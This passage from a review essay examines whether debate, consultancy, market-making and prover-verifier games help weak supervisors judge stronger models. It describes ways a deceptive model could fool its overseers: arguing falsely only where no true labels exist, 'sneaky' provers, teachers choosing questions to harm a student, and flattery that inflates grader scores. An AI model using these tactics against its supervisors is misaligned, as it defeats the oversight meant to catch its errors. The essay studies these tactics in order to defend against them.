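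The human result is encouraging but tentative. The two groups started 10 points apart, and the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be chance. There was no control group that answered twice without reading anything, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. The debaters also had to stay consistent with a general claim, which sometimes forced the dishonest one into an easily refuted lie, such as denying that any supersonic airliner had ever worked.

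Among the large models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The smallest models did worst. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% after it, mostly because it favored whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, so it sided with the first speaker about 70% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar bias. Both models had answered many of the questions correctly before the debate, then switched to wrong answers because of the order of the arguments.

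### Averages that stand still while judges move

Carro and colleagues instructed judge models to hold a true or false general belief and measured their accuracy before and after debate. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%. But the debates gave each judge a good case for what it had been told to believe, so accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

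Consultancy had moved both groups of Claude judges the other way, towards the middle, as would happen if the judge followed its only adviser. Debate reduced that deference, but GPT-5.2 and Claude then relied more on their assigned beliefs. Other models responded better to debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% among judges given the false belief, and from 97.0% to 100% among those given the true one.

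### Why people gained and models often did not

Carro and colleagues favor prior knowledge as the explanation. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so models without an assigned belief had few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to lose. The table supports this. If judges corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the rates people did, debate would help any judge that starts below about 77% accuracy and hurt any that starts above it. A judge starting at 85% would fall to about 81%, not far from where Claude ended up. The experiments with hidden stories also support the explanation, since model judges who could not know the answer gained a great deal from debate.

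By these rates, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models used debates at least as well as people did. The study's title is therefore too strong in saying that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. But the models' rates are based on few wrong answers (Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of 16), and prior knowledge should make a correct answer easier for a model to keep. Prior knowledge also can't explain the results for Gemma, which could not judge a debate.

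The size of the ability gap is a less convincing explanation. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. Claude Sonnet 4 would then be too close and the small open models too far. But people gained the most, though the researchers assume they are furthest below the debaters, and GPT-5.2 gained even though it is a strong model. A single scale of ability probably hides the difference that matters, which is between knowing the answer and being able to follow the argument. A person can follow an argument about whether anyone has made mirror-image molecules without knowing the answer, whereas Gemma often knew the answer but could not follow the argument. Elasky and colleagues draw the same distinction in their two conditions, that the judge has something to learn from the critic and is able to check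 it.

The assigned beliefs are artificial, and they probably explain most of the opposite movements. Models were instructed to answer from a given perspective but to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its false belief may have been obeying the first instruction. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had no assigned belief, but became less accurate after debate when it was assigned a false one. People's false beliefs were their own and fairly weak, with an average confidence of about 58 out of 100 before the debate. The results for models with assigned beliefs are therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a false belief it had acquired in training.

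### Panels of judges

A developer could try to make up for weak judges by using several. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority vote. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, though their confidence rose.

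When the judges were models, no voting method raised accuracy significantly, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority abandoned right answers during discussion. Discussion helped only in panels of seven built from different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personalities. Copies of the same model can also make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem.

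### Rhetoric without reasons

If a judge checks an answer, adding a sentence that gives no reason to believe the answer should not change its score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* by having 14 models give wrong solutions to mathematics problems a score out of 5. Without changing the mathematics, the researchers added lines that flattered the judge, claimed an expert had approved the solution, or said the judge had supported similar reasoning before.

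All 14 models gave higher marks to some of the embellished solutions. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the largest average increase, 8%, raising its marks on a set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 after an appeal to its own past judgements. Appeals to pity usually failed. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. For example, the appeal to consistency swayed Qwen2.5-72B more easily than the 14B version. Warning the judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

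These increases are modest, and the models are old. The scores before any rhetoric was added are more worrying. GPT-3.5-turbo gave these wrong solutions about 4 out of 5 on average, and Qwen2.5-72B gave them between 2.6 and 3.6. Some of that may be fair credit for partly correct work, but a judge that misses the error needs little persuasion to give a wrong solution a high score.

### Training models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones

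Making a judge harder to persuade also makes it harder to correct, as Brown and colleagues found when they told their judge not to defer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing parts of a model likewise reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer in nearly every condition. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) scores models on both kinds of change.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tried to train models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. Each reply earned points for a right answer and for every right answer that later followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and where it should give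 way.

Their results for Llama-3.1-70B show why the balance matters. The original model adopted false answers in 61% of attempts to misinform it. Training it only to resist cut this to 15%, and balanced training cut it to 23%. But the model trained only to resist also became much less accurate, though its accuracy varied widely between training runs. It was right 44% of the time both before and after being asked "Are you sure?", and it hardly ever changed its answer. The model with balanced training stayed at 73% after the same question, while the original fell from 73% to 40%. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%.

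Other researchers try to make the model check. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to treat insistence, claimed expertise and emotional appeals as reasons to re-check an answer, but not to change it. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a model received guidance that misstated the condition "divides 6" as "equals 6". The untrained version followed the guidance, while the trained one went back to the original question and solved it. The researchers picked this as one of a few examples to illustrate the change.

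*Under the Influence* (2026) uses one query to extract the action an adviser recommends and another, which omits the adviser's argument, to estimate how good the result would be. This should protect the estimate from rhetoric, but it only works if the model can judge the result unaided. It also discards any reasoning in the argument that could have helped.

Balanced training has a related limit. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their trained models switched answers when they considered the new answer likely and their current one unlikely. The other speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. This is sensible when a model judges plausibility well, but a model trained this way would still accept a false answer that it found more plausible than the true one. Weak supervisors are especially prone to that mistake.

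## Training a supervisor on arguments with true labels

A developer who knows the right answers to some questions can use them to teach a supervisor to judge arguments. The trained supervisor then labels questions whose answers the developer doesn't know, and the strong model learns from those labels. Lang and colleagues carried out this whole sequence. Debate did better in all their comparisons, but the margins were small and the debaters' behavior never changed.

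### From debates to labels

The experiment used four datasets: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions that require common sense about everyday situations (CosmosQA), and people's preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH). Lang and colleagues turned each into a series of right-or-wrong judgements, with equal numbers of each. They took at most 20,000 examples per dataset, split them in half, and proceeded as follows:

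1. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen-14B, debate each example for three turns. The first argues that the proposed answer is correct, the second argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
2. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-7B, trains on the first half of the examples. It reads the question, the proposed answer and the debate, and learns to predict the true label. The researchers train four such supervisors, each on debates generated with a different random seed.
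3. The four supervisors label the second half, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. Qwen-14B, the model that wrote the debates, trains on these averages.

For comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter supervisor on true labels without arguments, then trained the strong model on that supervisor's labels. They also tried replacing debate with either a single turn of consultancy, in which Qwen-14B argued for a randomly chosen answer, or a version of market-making.

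*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a relative of debate called market making. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model, the trader, gives whatever argument will move that prediction furthest. The market maker then predicts again given that argument, and this repeats until the prediction settles. Ideally, it settles on what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. A lie should not last, because the trader can earn a reward in a later round by exposing it and moving the prediction back. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could still settle on a falsehood if people find the false arguments more convincing.

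Lang and colleagues used only one round, so there was no later round to expose a lie. The supervisor that had been trained without arguments picked an answer, and Qwen-14B argued for the other one.

The table gives the student's accuracy, with the performance gap recovered in brackets.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor without arguments | Student, no arguments | Student, consultancy | Student, market-making | Student, one debate supervisor | Student, four debate supervisors | Strong model trained on true labels |
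|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% (44.1%) | 91.5% (44.1%) | 91.6% (47.1%) | 91.7% (50.0%) | 92.6% (76.5%) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% (51.3%) | 87.8% (46.2%) | 87.6% (41.0%) | 88.2% (56.4%) | 88.7% (69.2%) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% (30.4%) | 88.3% (34.8%) | 88.2% (30.4%) | 88.4% (39.1%) | 88.8% (56.5%) | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% (35.0%) | 49.3% (25.0%) | 49.5% (35.0%) | 49.5% (35.0%) | 50.2% (70.0%) | 50.8% |

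The percentages in brackets look large because the gaps are so narrow. Debate raised the student's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over plain training. On a SciQ test set of 2,000 items, 1.1 points is about 22 more right answers, and Lang and colleagues give no margins of error. The AnthropicHH result should probably be ignored. Even the model trained on true labels was right only 50.8% of the time, so the 70% recovery there is a change of 1.4 points around chance. Still, debate also did best on the three other datasets, which would be surprising if it had no effect.

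The one-sided arguments barely changed the student's accuracy. Compared with plain training, consultancy changed it by between −0.2 and +0.1 points, and market-making by between −0.4 and +0.1. The consultant was wrong half the time, so a student that believed whatever it read would have done far worse.

A fuller test of market-making had mixed results. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) let a model, without any training, revise its judgement up to ten times while a copy of itself, the trader, argued for changes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 points on each of five benchmarks, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B lost accuracy on four of the five. Gho and colleagues assumed that the trader took part in good faith and did not test a deceptive one.

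### How much the debates contributed

A single supervisor trained on debates improved the student by only 0.2 points on three datasets and not at all on the fourth. Averaging four supervisors trained on the same debates added at most another 0.2 points. Averaging four trained on different debates added 0.4 to 0.9 points to the single supervisor's result, so most of the benefit depended on having several debates about each question. Each debate draws separately on what the strong model knows, and a false claim in one may not appear in another.

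This benefit may not be specific to debate. Four different consultancies on each question might have done almost as well, and Lang and colleagues don't say whether their consultancy and market-making supervisors were also groups of four. If they were single supervisors, the fairer comparison is with the single debate supervisor, which led consultancy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Accuracy also jumped between three supervisors and four and then levelled off, whereas averaging normally brings diminishing gains from the start, so some of the jump may be noise.

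Debates of more than three turns made the student less accurate. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the debaters' trouble following long transcripts and keeping to their instructions. The result doesn't support the idea that longer debates help by narrowing the dispute, but these debaters may have been too weak to test it.

The larger problem is that Lang and colleagues report only the final student's accuracy. We don't know how often the debate-trained supervisors were right, so we can't count their helpful and harmful switches. The performance gap recovered doesn't help, because its baseline is always the supervisor trained without arguments. A student could recover 76.5% of the gap by avoiding its supervisor's mistakes or by copying a supervisor that had improved.

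We also can't infer the supervisor's accuracy from the student's. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of combining weak supervisors on SciQ. One gave labels that were 71.9% accurate and the other 71.4%, but the largest student did slightly worse with the more accurate labels (73.1% against 73.8%).

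Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, offer a mathematical reason for such reversals. In their simplest case, the student can represent some patterns exactly and others not at all. If $e$ is the supervisor's error, $e_{\text{in}}$ the part of it that the student can represent and $e_{\text{out}}$ the rest, then

$$\text{supervisor's risk} = \lVert e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = A + \lVert e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2$$

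Risk here means average squared error, and $A$ is the risk the student would have even with true labels. The student inherits the first part of the supervisor's error and filters out the second. In one example, the supervisors have an average risk of 5 in both of two worlds, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The proofs cover simple linear students, so they are only a guide to what happens inside a language model.

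Lang and colleagues added debates to the supervisors' input but don't describe doing the same for the student. If the student doesn't see the debates, a supervisor's error will look nearly random to it when the cause is one debater who happened to phrase a falsehood well, and the student may learn past it. But if the debaters make a convincing false case on every question about magnetism, the labels will be wrong in a pattern that the student can learn.

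### A supervisor that reads debates without training on them

Sang and colleagues also tested debate, but they skipped the step in which the supervisor learns from true labels. Their supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model, read debates between copies of a 7-billion-parameter model while labelling SciQ answers. The larger model then trained on those labels.

| What the supervisor read | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
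|---|---|---|
| The question and answer alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Arguments after one round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Arguments after two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Arguments after three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |

Debate made this supervisor less accurate, and the student slightly less accurate too. In one printed failure, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". One debater defended hydrogen as the most abundant element in living organisms, and the other replied that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon. The supervisor accepted hydrogen, which it had rejected when it saw no debate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt with the debate, as printed, allowed only a yes or no, while the other prompt let the model explain its answer, which may have helped.

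Sang and colleagues suggest that long arguments confused such a small model, and that debate may not suit science questions with definite answers. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the gains Lang and colleagues later reported on the same dataset. Lang and colleagues' supervisors were larger as well as trained, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of training.

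The last row of the table shows that the supervisor could use the strong model's help in another form. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote background knowledge about the question without arguing for or against the answer. This may have been easier to use than the arguments because half of the arguments defended a falsehood. But it depended on the strong model trying to be informative, since a deceptive model could slant background knowledge as easily as an argument.

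More capable supervisors can resist deception without special training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the researchers told Sonnet that its listener was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. These low rates would be weak evidence of resistance to deception if Haiku also rejected many right answers.

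### Why true labels protect

A supervisor trained on true labels learns how closely each feature of an argument correlates with the truth. In this experiment, the consultant's choice of side was no evidence of which answer was true, as with the coin-tossing adviser described earlier, so training would have discouraged the supervisor from simply adopting the consultant's answer. The supervisor could still learn from the content of the arguments, such as which facts tended to appear in arguments for true answers. This probably explains why bad advice did so little damage. The quiz takers whom Claude misled had no comparable practice with known answers.

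Under market-making, a supervisor could learn to distrust arguments. The supervisor trained without arguments was right on 90% of SciQ questions, and Qwen-14B always argued for the answer that supervisor had rejected, so about 90% of its arguments supported the wrong answer. A new supervisor could do well by always choosing the answer the argument opposed, which would reproduce the first supervisor's answers. Lang and colleagues did not check whether this happened, but it would explain why market-making gave almost the same results as using no arguments.

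Such a supervisor would be well protected against this arguer but unable to judge an honest one correctly. Training on true labels reinforces any rule that works on the labelled questions, and the best rule may depend on how often the strong model is right on those questions.

### Where the protection ends

Suppose that during training, the strong model's arguments point to the true answer 90% of the time, and the supervisor's own reading of a question is right 70% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, and the two sources make independent errors. They disagree on 34 questions in 100. The argument is right on 27 of these and the supervisor's reading on 7, so the supervisor learns to follow the argument whenever they disagree. This raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%.

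The supervisor then labels new questions, on which the arguments are right only half the time. It still follows them, so its accuracy falls to 50%, compared with the 70% it would have reached alone. Out of 100 questions, the arguments lead it to wrong answers on 35 that it would have answered correctly, and they correct only 15 that it would have gotten wrong. With these numbers, the trust it learned in training lowers its accuracy whenever the arguments are right on less than 70% of the new questions.

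The supervisor stays confident on the new questions even though its labels are less accurate. It learned in training that an answer is 95% likely to be true when the argument agrees with its own reading, and 79% likely when it follows the argument against its own reading. On the new questions, such answers are true only 70% and 30% of the time. If a developer kept only the most confident labels, 70% of them would be correct, which is no better than the supervisor does without any arguments.

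This can happen even if nobody is dishonest. Developers have true labels mainly for questions that people can already answer, and a strong model may make more mistakes on harder ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* shows that a change of questions can badly harm weak-to-strong training even without arguments. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs with true labels, then had it label 19 kinds of corrupted photographs. For 11 of the 19, the strong student trained on those labels ended up less accurate than its weak supervisor.

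Averaging several supervisors helped only partly. On three other image datasets, where the new pictures came from different camera locations, hospitals or periods, plain training recovered an average of 1.8% of the performance gap. Averaging three supervisors raised this to 10.4%. Jeon and colleagues reached 16.1% by first training the student on examples where the supervisors agreed, then letting it learn how much weight to give each supervisor. That method relies on supervisors usually being right when they agree, which is less likely when they have all read arguments from the same strong model.

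A deceptive model could cause the same change on purpose by arguing honestly wherever it expects the developer to have true labels. It could also do this without lowering its overall accuracy. If it is right on 90% of the new questions but chooses which 10% to argue falsely, the supervisor will score exactly as it did in training, and all of the supervisor's errors may concern the safety of the code.

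None of the debaters in Lang and colleagues' experiment did this. On every question, one debater defended the true answer and one the false answer, both when the supervisors were learning and when they were labelling. Debate prevents the simplest version of the problem, since a supervisor that always sees arguments for both answers can't learn to pick an answer merely because a model argued for it. But it can learn to pick the answer with the better argument. If the strong model usually argues better for the true answer, and then argues badly for it on a few chosen questions, the supervisor will pick the wrong answer on those questions.

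### Practising on deliberate lies

Developers can reduce the danger by choosing what the supervisor trains on. The judge from the earlier example finds a flaw in 70% of false arguments and wrongly thinks it has found one in 10% of true arguments. This calculation leaves out the judge's own reading of the question. If 90% of the arguments are true, an argument in which the judge finds a flaw is still true 56% of the time, so the judge scores best by following every argument and ignoring the flaws it finds. If half the arguments are false, the judge does much better by acting on those flaws.

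| Share of arguments that are right | Judge that always follows | Judge that acts on the flaws it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% |

A judge trained on mostly honest arguments therefore learns the first policy, which is fragile. Training it on many false arguments lowers its accuracy by two points if the strong model is honest, but prevents a severe loss of accuracy if the model is dishonest. The calculation assumes that the judge stays equally good at finding flaws, which might not hold if the strong model lies more skilfully.

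Prover-verifier games repeatedly retrain the supervisor so that it can keep up with a model trained to deceive it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested one version in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, first learns from true labels to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a fresh verifier, and repeat.

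With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers. A verifier made with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all the attacks after its first round, within the training time allowed. Attackers could still fool one made with a thousandth until the fourth round of retraining. The attackers were trained with only three kinds of reward, so this doesn't prove that the verifiers could resist every attacker of the same ability.

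A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak for the game to work. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool either, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

A verifier trained on true labels can still learn the wrong thing, even when half the solutions are deliberately misleading. In one variation with a different reward, the verifier did not consistently become harder for later provers to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles had developed distinct styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the mathematics. A sneaky prover could then fool the verifier by changing its style.

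Unlike the verifier, contractors who had not trained on the lies became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, though they became better at judging the helpful prover's work. They had 45 seconds per solution, and some of the later errors were as small as a mistake in turning a sentence into an equation. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the game protects the supervisor trained in it but also produces a model that is better at deceiving people who were not.

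The game also made the prover worse at mathematics. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% after training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee instead have one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy (56.9% against 57.0%), whereas training with their version of the original game gave 22.3%. The sneaky translator again took longer to fool the verifier in the second round, but Kim and Lee ran only two rounds and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

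### Counting the harmful switches

The closest successor to the work of Lang and colleagues does measure how arguments affect the supervisor. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether online videos were scams. In their system, ScamCourt, one debater always argues that the video is a scam and another that it isn't, and a program checks that their quotations are genuine. They trained the judge on 5,290 videos with true labels, and usually included debates.

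One test video is titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?". The defence quoted the title as evidence that the video was an investigation. The prosecution quoted the description, which invited viewers to join through the speaker's own link. Both quotations were genuine, so the judge had to interpret them, and it correctly called the video a scam.

Wang and colleagues then showed each judge misleading arguments written by GPT-5.5 and counted how many of its right answers became wrong. They tested two small models as judges, each with no training, after training on true labels alone, and after training on debates.

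| Judge | Accuracy | Right answers lost after one misleading argument | Right answers lost after a full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters), untrained | 82.3% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Trained on labels alone | 92.7% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Trained on debates | 93.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.1V (9 billion parameters), untrained | 83.8% | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Trained on labels alone | 92.9% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
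| Trained on debates | 94.4% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Training on labels alone made the Qwen judge much more accurate but also easier to mislead, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the new weakness. Training on debates reduced harmful switches for both models, even when the judge read only the misleading side. Its training debates had always included both sides. The Qwen judge also kept nearly all its accuracy when it labelled videos without a debate (93.3%), so it did not need arguments to use what it had learned.

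This is good evidence that true labels can teach a supervisor to resist misleading arguments, but the experiment has limits. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments in the test and, by the same method, many of those in the training material, so the judge wasn't tested on arguments from an unfamiliar source. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often arguments corrected the judge's mistakes. Without that figure, we can't rule out that the judge kept its right answers by learning to ignore arguments. The debaters were built from the same small model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection holds against a stronger debater.

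### Where the true labels come from

This protection depends on labels that the arguments haven't influenced. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a GPT-4 judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, but used human judges' verdicts as labels. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. If the mistakes were random, the GPT-4 judge could learn to avoid repeating many of them. But the human judges had read the same arguments, and wherever a falsehood had persuaded them, the labels taught the GPT-4 judge to accept it too.

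Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less useful where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope a verifier trained on many kinds of problem would also work on problems without labels, but they trained on only one kind and did not test this.

A small number of true labels may help a lot. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small labelled set to train a model that predicts, from a weak supervisor's internal activity, which of the supervisor's labels are right. The strong student then trains only on the labels predicted to be right. Li and Cai prove that some true labels are necessary in their setting. They construct two worlds in which each supervisor gives the same answers in both, but the best way to weight the supervisors differs, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which weighting is better. Agreement among supervisors can't reveal a mistake they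 all make. This limit is more serious if they share the strong model's errors, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns.

The most useful true labels come from the new questions. In the example where the supervisor's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, a developer could check 20 of its new labels at random and stop if 14 or fewer were right. This rule would miss the collapse about 2% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. Selective deception is much harder to catch. If the strong model argues falsely on one question in 100, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including such a question, and the developer can recognize it only if they can find the true answer without the strong model's help.

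## Errors that stay with the learner after the argument is gone

Without true labels, nothing in training corrects a supervisor that accepts a bad argument. The supervisor then learns from the argument itself, as when developers fine-tune a small model on a larger one's explanations, or when a person learns an unfamiliar subject by asking a chatbot. To test whether this has made the supervisor worse, researchers have to remove the argument, ask new questions, and compare the answers with those of a supervisor that never saw the argument.

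Of the studies described earlier, *Don't be Fooled* comes closest to this case. It found that people reasoned worse after the AI was gone if it had given them wrong explanations for right answers. The other evidence comes from a small model that read misleading explanations, people who followed a biased AI's labels, and models trained on false documents or on another model's output. Applying that evidence to supervisors is mostly inference.

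### A teacher that chooses when to explain

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) describes an early test of whether a stronger model can mislead a weaker one. The student was Flan-T5-Large, a language model with 780 million parameters, and the teacher was a larger model from the same family. The student answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert. Working alone, it wrote a short explanation and then an answer, and it was right 58.5% of the time. When the teacher intervened, it changed only the student's prompt, not its weights. The teacher's explanation replaced the student's own, and the student only had to answer. The explanation supplied facts or reasoning steps but did not state the answer.

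The researchers tried two ways of making the teacher harm the student. In the first, the teacher wrote its usual explanations but chose which questions to explain, starting with those where it expected an explanation to raise the student's confidence in the right answer the least. In the second, the teacher learned to write false explanations by imitating examples that the researchers had altered. One said that strawberries grow high up on a tree, to make picking them seem suitable for someone with back pain.

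| Share of questions explained | Chosen at random | Chosen to do harm | Chosen to help | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 50.8% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 64.3% | 53.4% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| All | 63.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.7% |

When the teacher chose which questions to explain, the student's accuracy fell to chance once the teacher had explained 60% of them. False explanations lowered accuracy by only about 2 points compared with ordinary ones, and the student was still more accurate than it was without the teacher.

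The choice of questions mattered so much because ordinary explanations were already changing many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. In a further test, the teacher ranked the questions using the student's actual confidence instead of an estimate. Explaining the most promising 60% raised accuracy to 81.5%, and explaining the rest lowered it to 63.0%. Ordinary explanations must therefore have turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 18% of the questions. A teacher that explained only that last 40% would have left the student with about 40% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and a check for deliberate lies in its explanations would have found none.

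The 2-point figure is a poor guide to how much damage false explanations can do. The ordinary explanations used for comparison score exactly the same as those for questions chosen to help the learner, so the false explanations were apparently given on those questions too. Saha and colleagues also note that many of the supposedly deceptive explanations were still helpful. A model better at deceiving, or the same model on less favourable questions, might have done much more harm.

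Both kinds of harm occurred while the student could see an explanation, so neither shows a lasting error. Another experiment in the paper tested new questions without explanations. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters answered them after a 65-billion-parameter teacher had added examples with explanations to its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 55.7% with two of these examples to 61.6% with ten. It reached 57.9% with ten examples that had no explanations and 53.9% with ten that it had explained itself.

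The teacher's lessons therefore carried over to new questions, but they were meant to help, and they stayed in the prompt throughout. The student's own explanations were presumably worse, and its accuracy fell by about 2 points as they accumulated. This hints that poor lessons also carry over, though the drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

### People who keep an AI's mistakes

People can't be reset by clearing a prompt. Vicente and Matute ran experiments on simulated medical cases in which participants first learned a simple rule, such as that a tissue sample with more dark cells than light ones meant the patient had a certain disease. Participants then classified samples while a supposed AI labelled each one positive or negative. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples in the first two experiments, but always wrong on those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Afterwards, participants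 classified more samples without the AI.

The same researchers repeated the procedure with 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). This time the AI was wrong on samples with 60% dark cells. One group never had the AI's help, and some of those who did had read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the samples the AI got wrong. The last column gives the share of the extra errors made with the AI's help that remained after the help was removed.

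| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was removed | People without the AI | Extra errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, later 5% | 45% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4%, later 6% | 58% |
| 2026, with warning | 32% | 15% | 4%, later 6% | 32% |

The comparison group in the third experiment from 2023 classified samples alone first and got the AI's help later, so its 7% comes from an earlier stage of the task. The other comparison groups had no help at any stage.

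Participants also extended the AI's error to cases it had never labelled. Some later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its mistake, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%, even though 81% of participants said they had noticed some of the AI's mistakes.

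It is less clear how much a warning helps. In the 2026 experiment shown in the table, the warned group's later error rate did not differ significantly from the unwarned or unassisted group's. In the preceding experiment, with 198 people, the same warning roughly halved later errors.

These results are good evidence that people can pick up a systematic error from an AI, but the AI gave only labels, without any argument. Everything also happened within one short session, about 13 minutes in the 2026 experiment, so the errors may not have lasted long. But participants knew the right rule and could see the cells. A supervisor who doesn't know how to answer a question has less to check the AI against, and an argument might give them a wrong rule that they could keep applying.

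### Bias that grows as it goes round

If the supervisor keeps an error, its labels can also pass that error back to the model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time.

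Another 50 people then did the task with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces. People answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last. A group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

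The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", its answers had the same 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it called every set of faces sad. If a strong model behaves like this small image classifier, a weak supervisor with noisy, slightly biased labels could teach it a much larger bias than the supervisor has.

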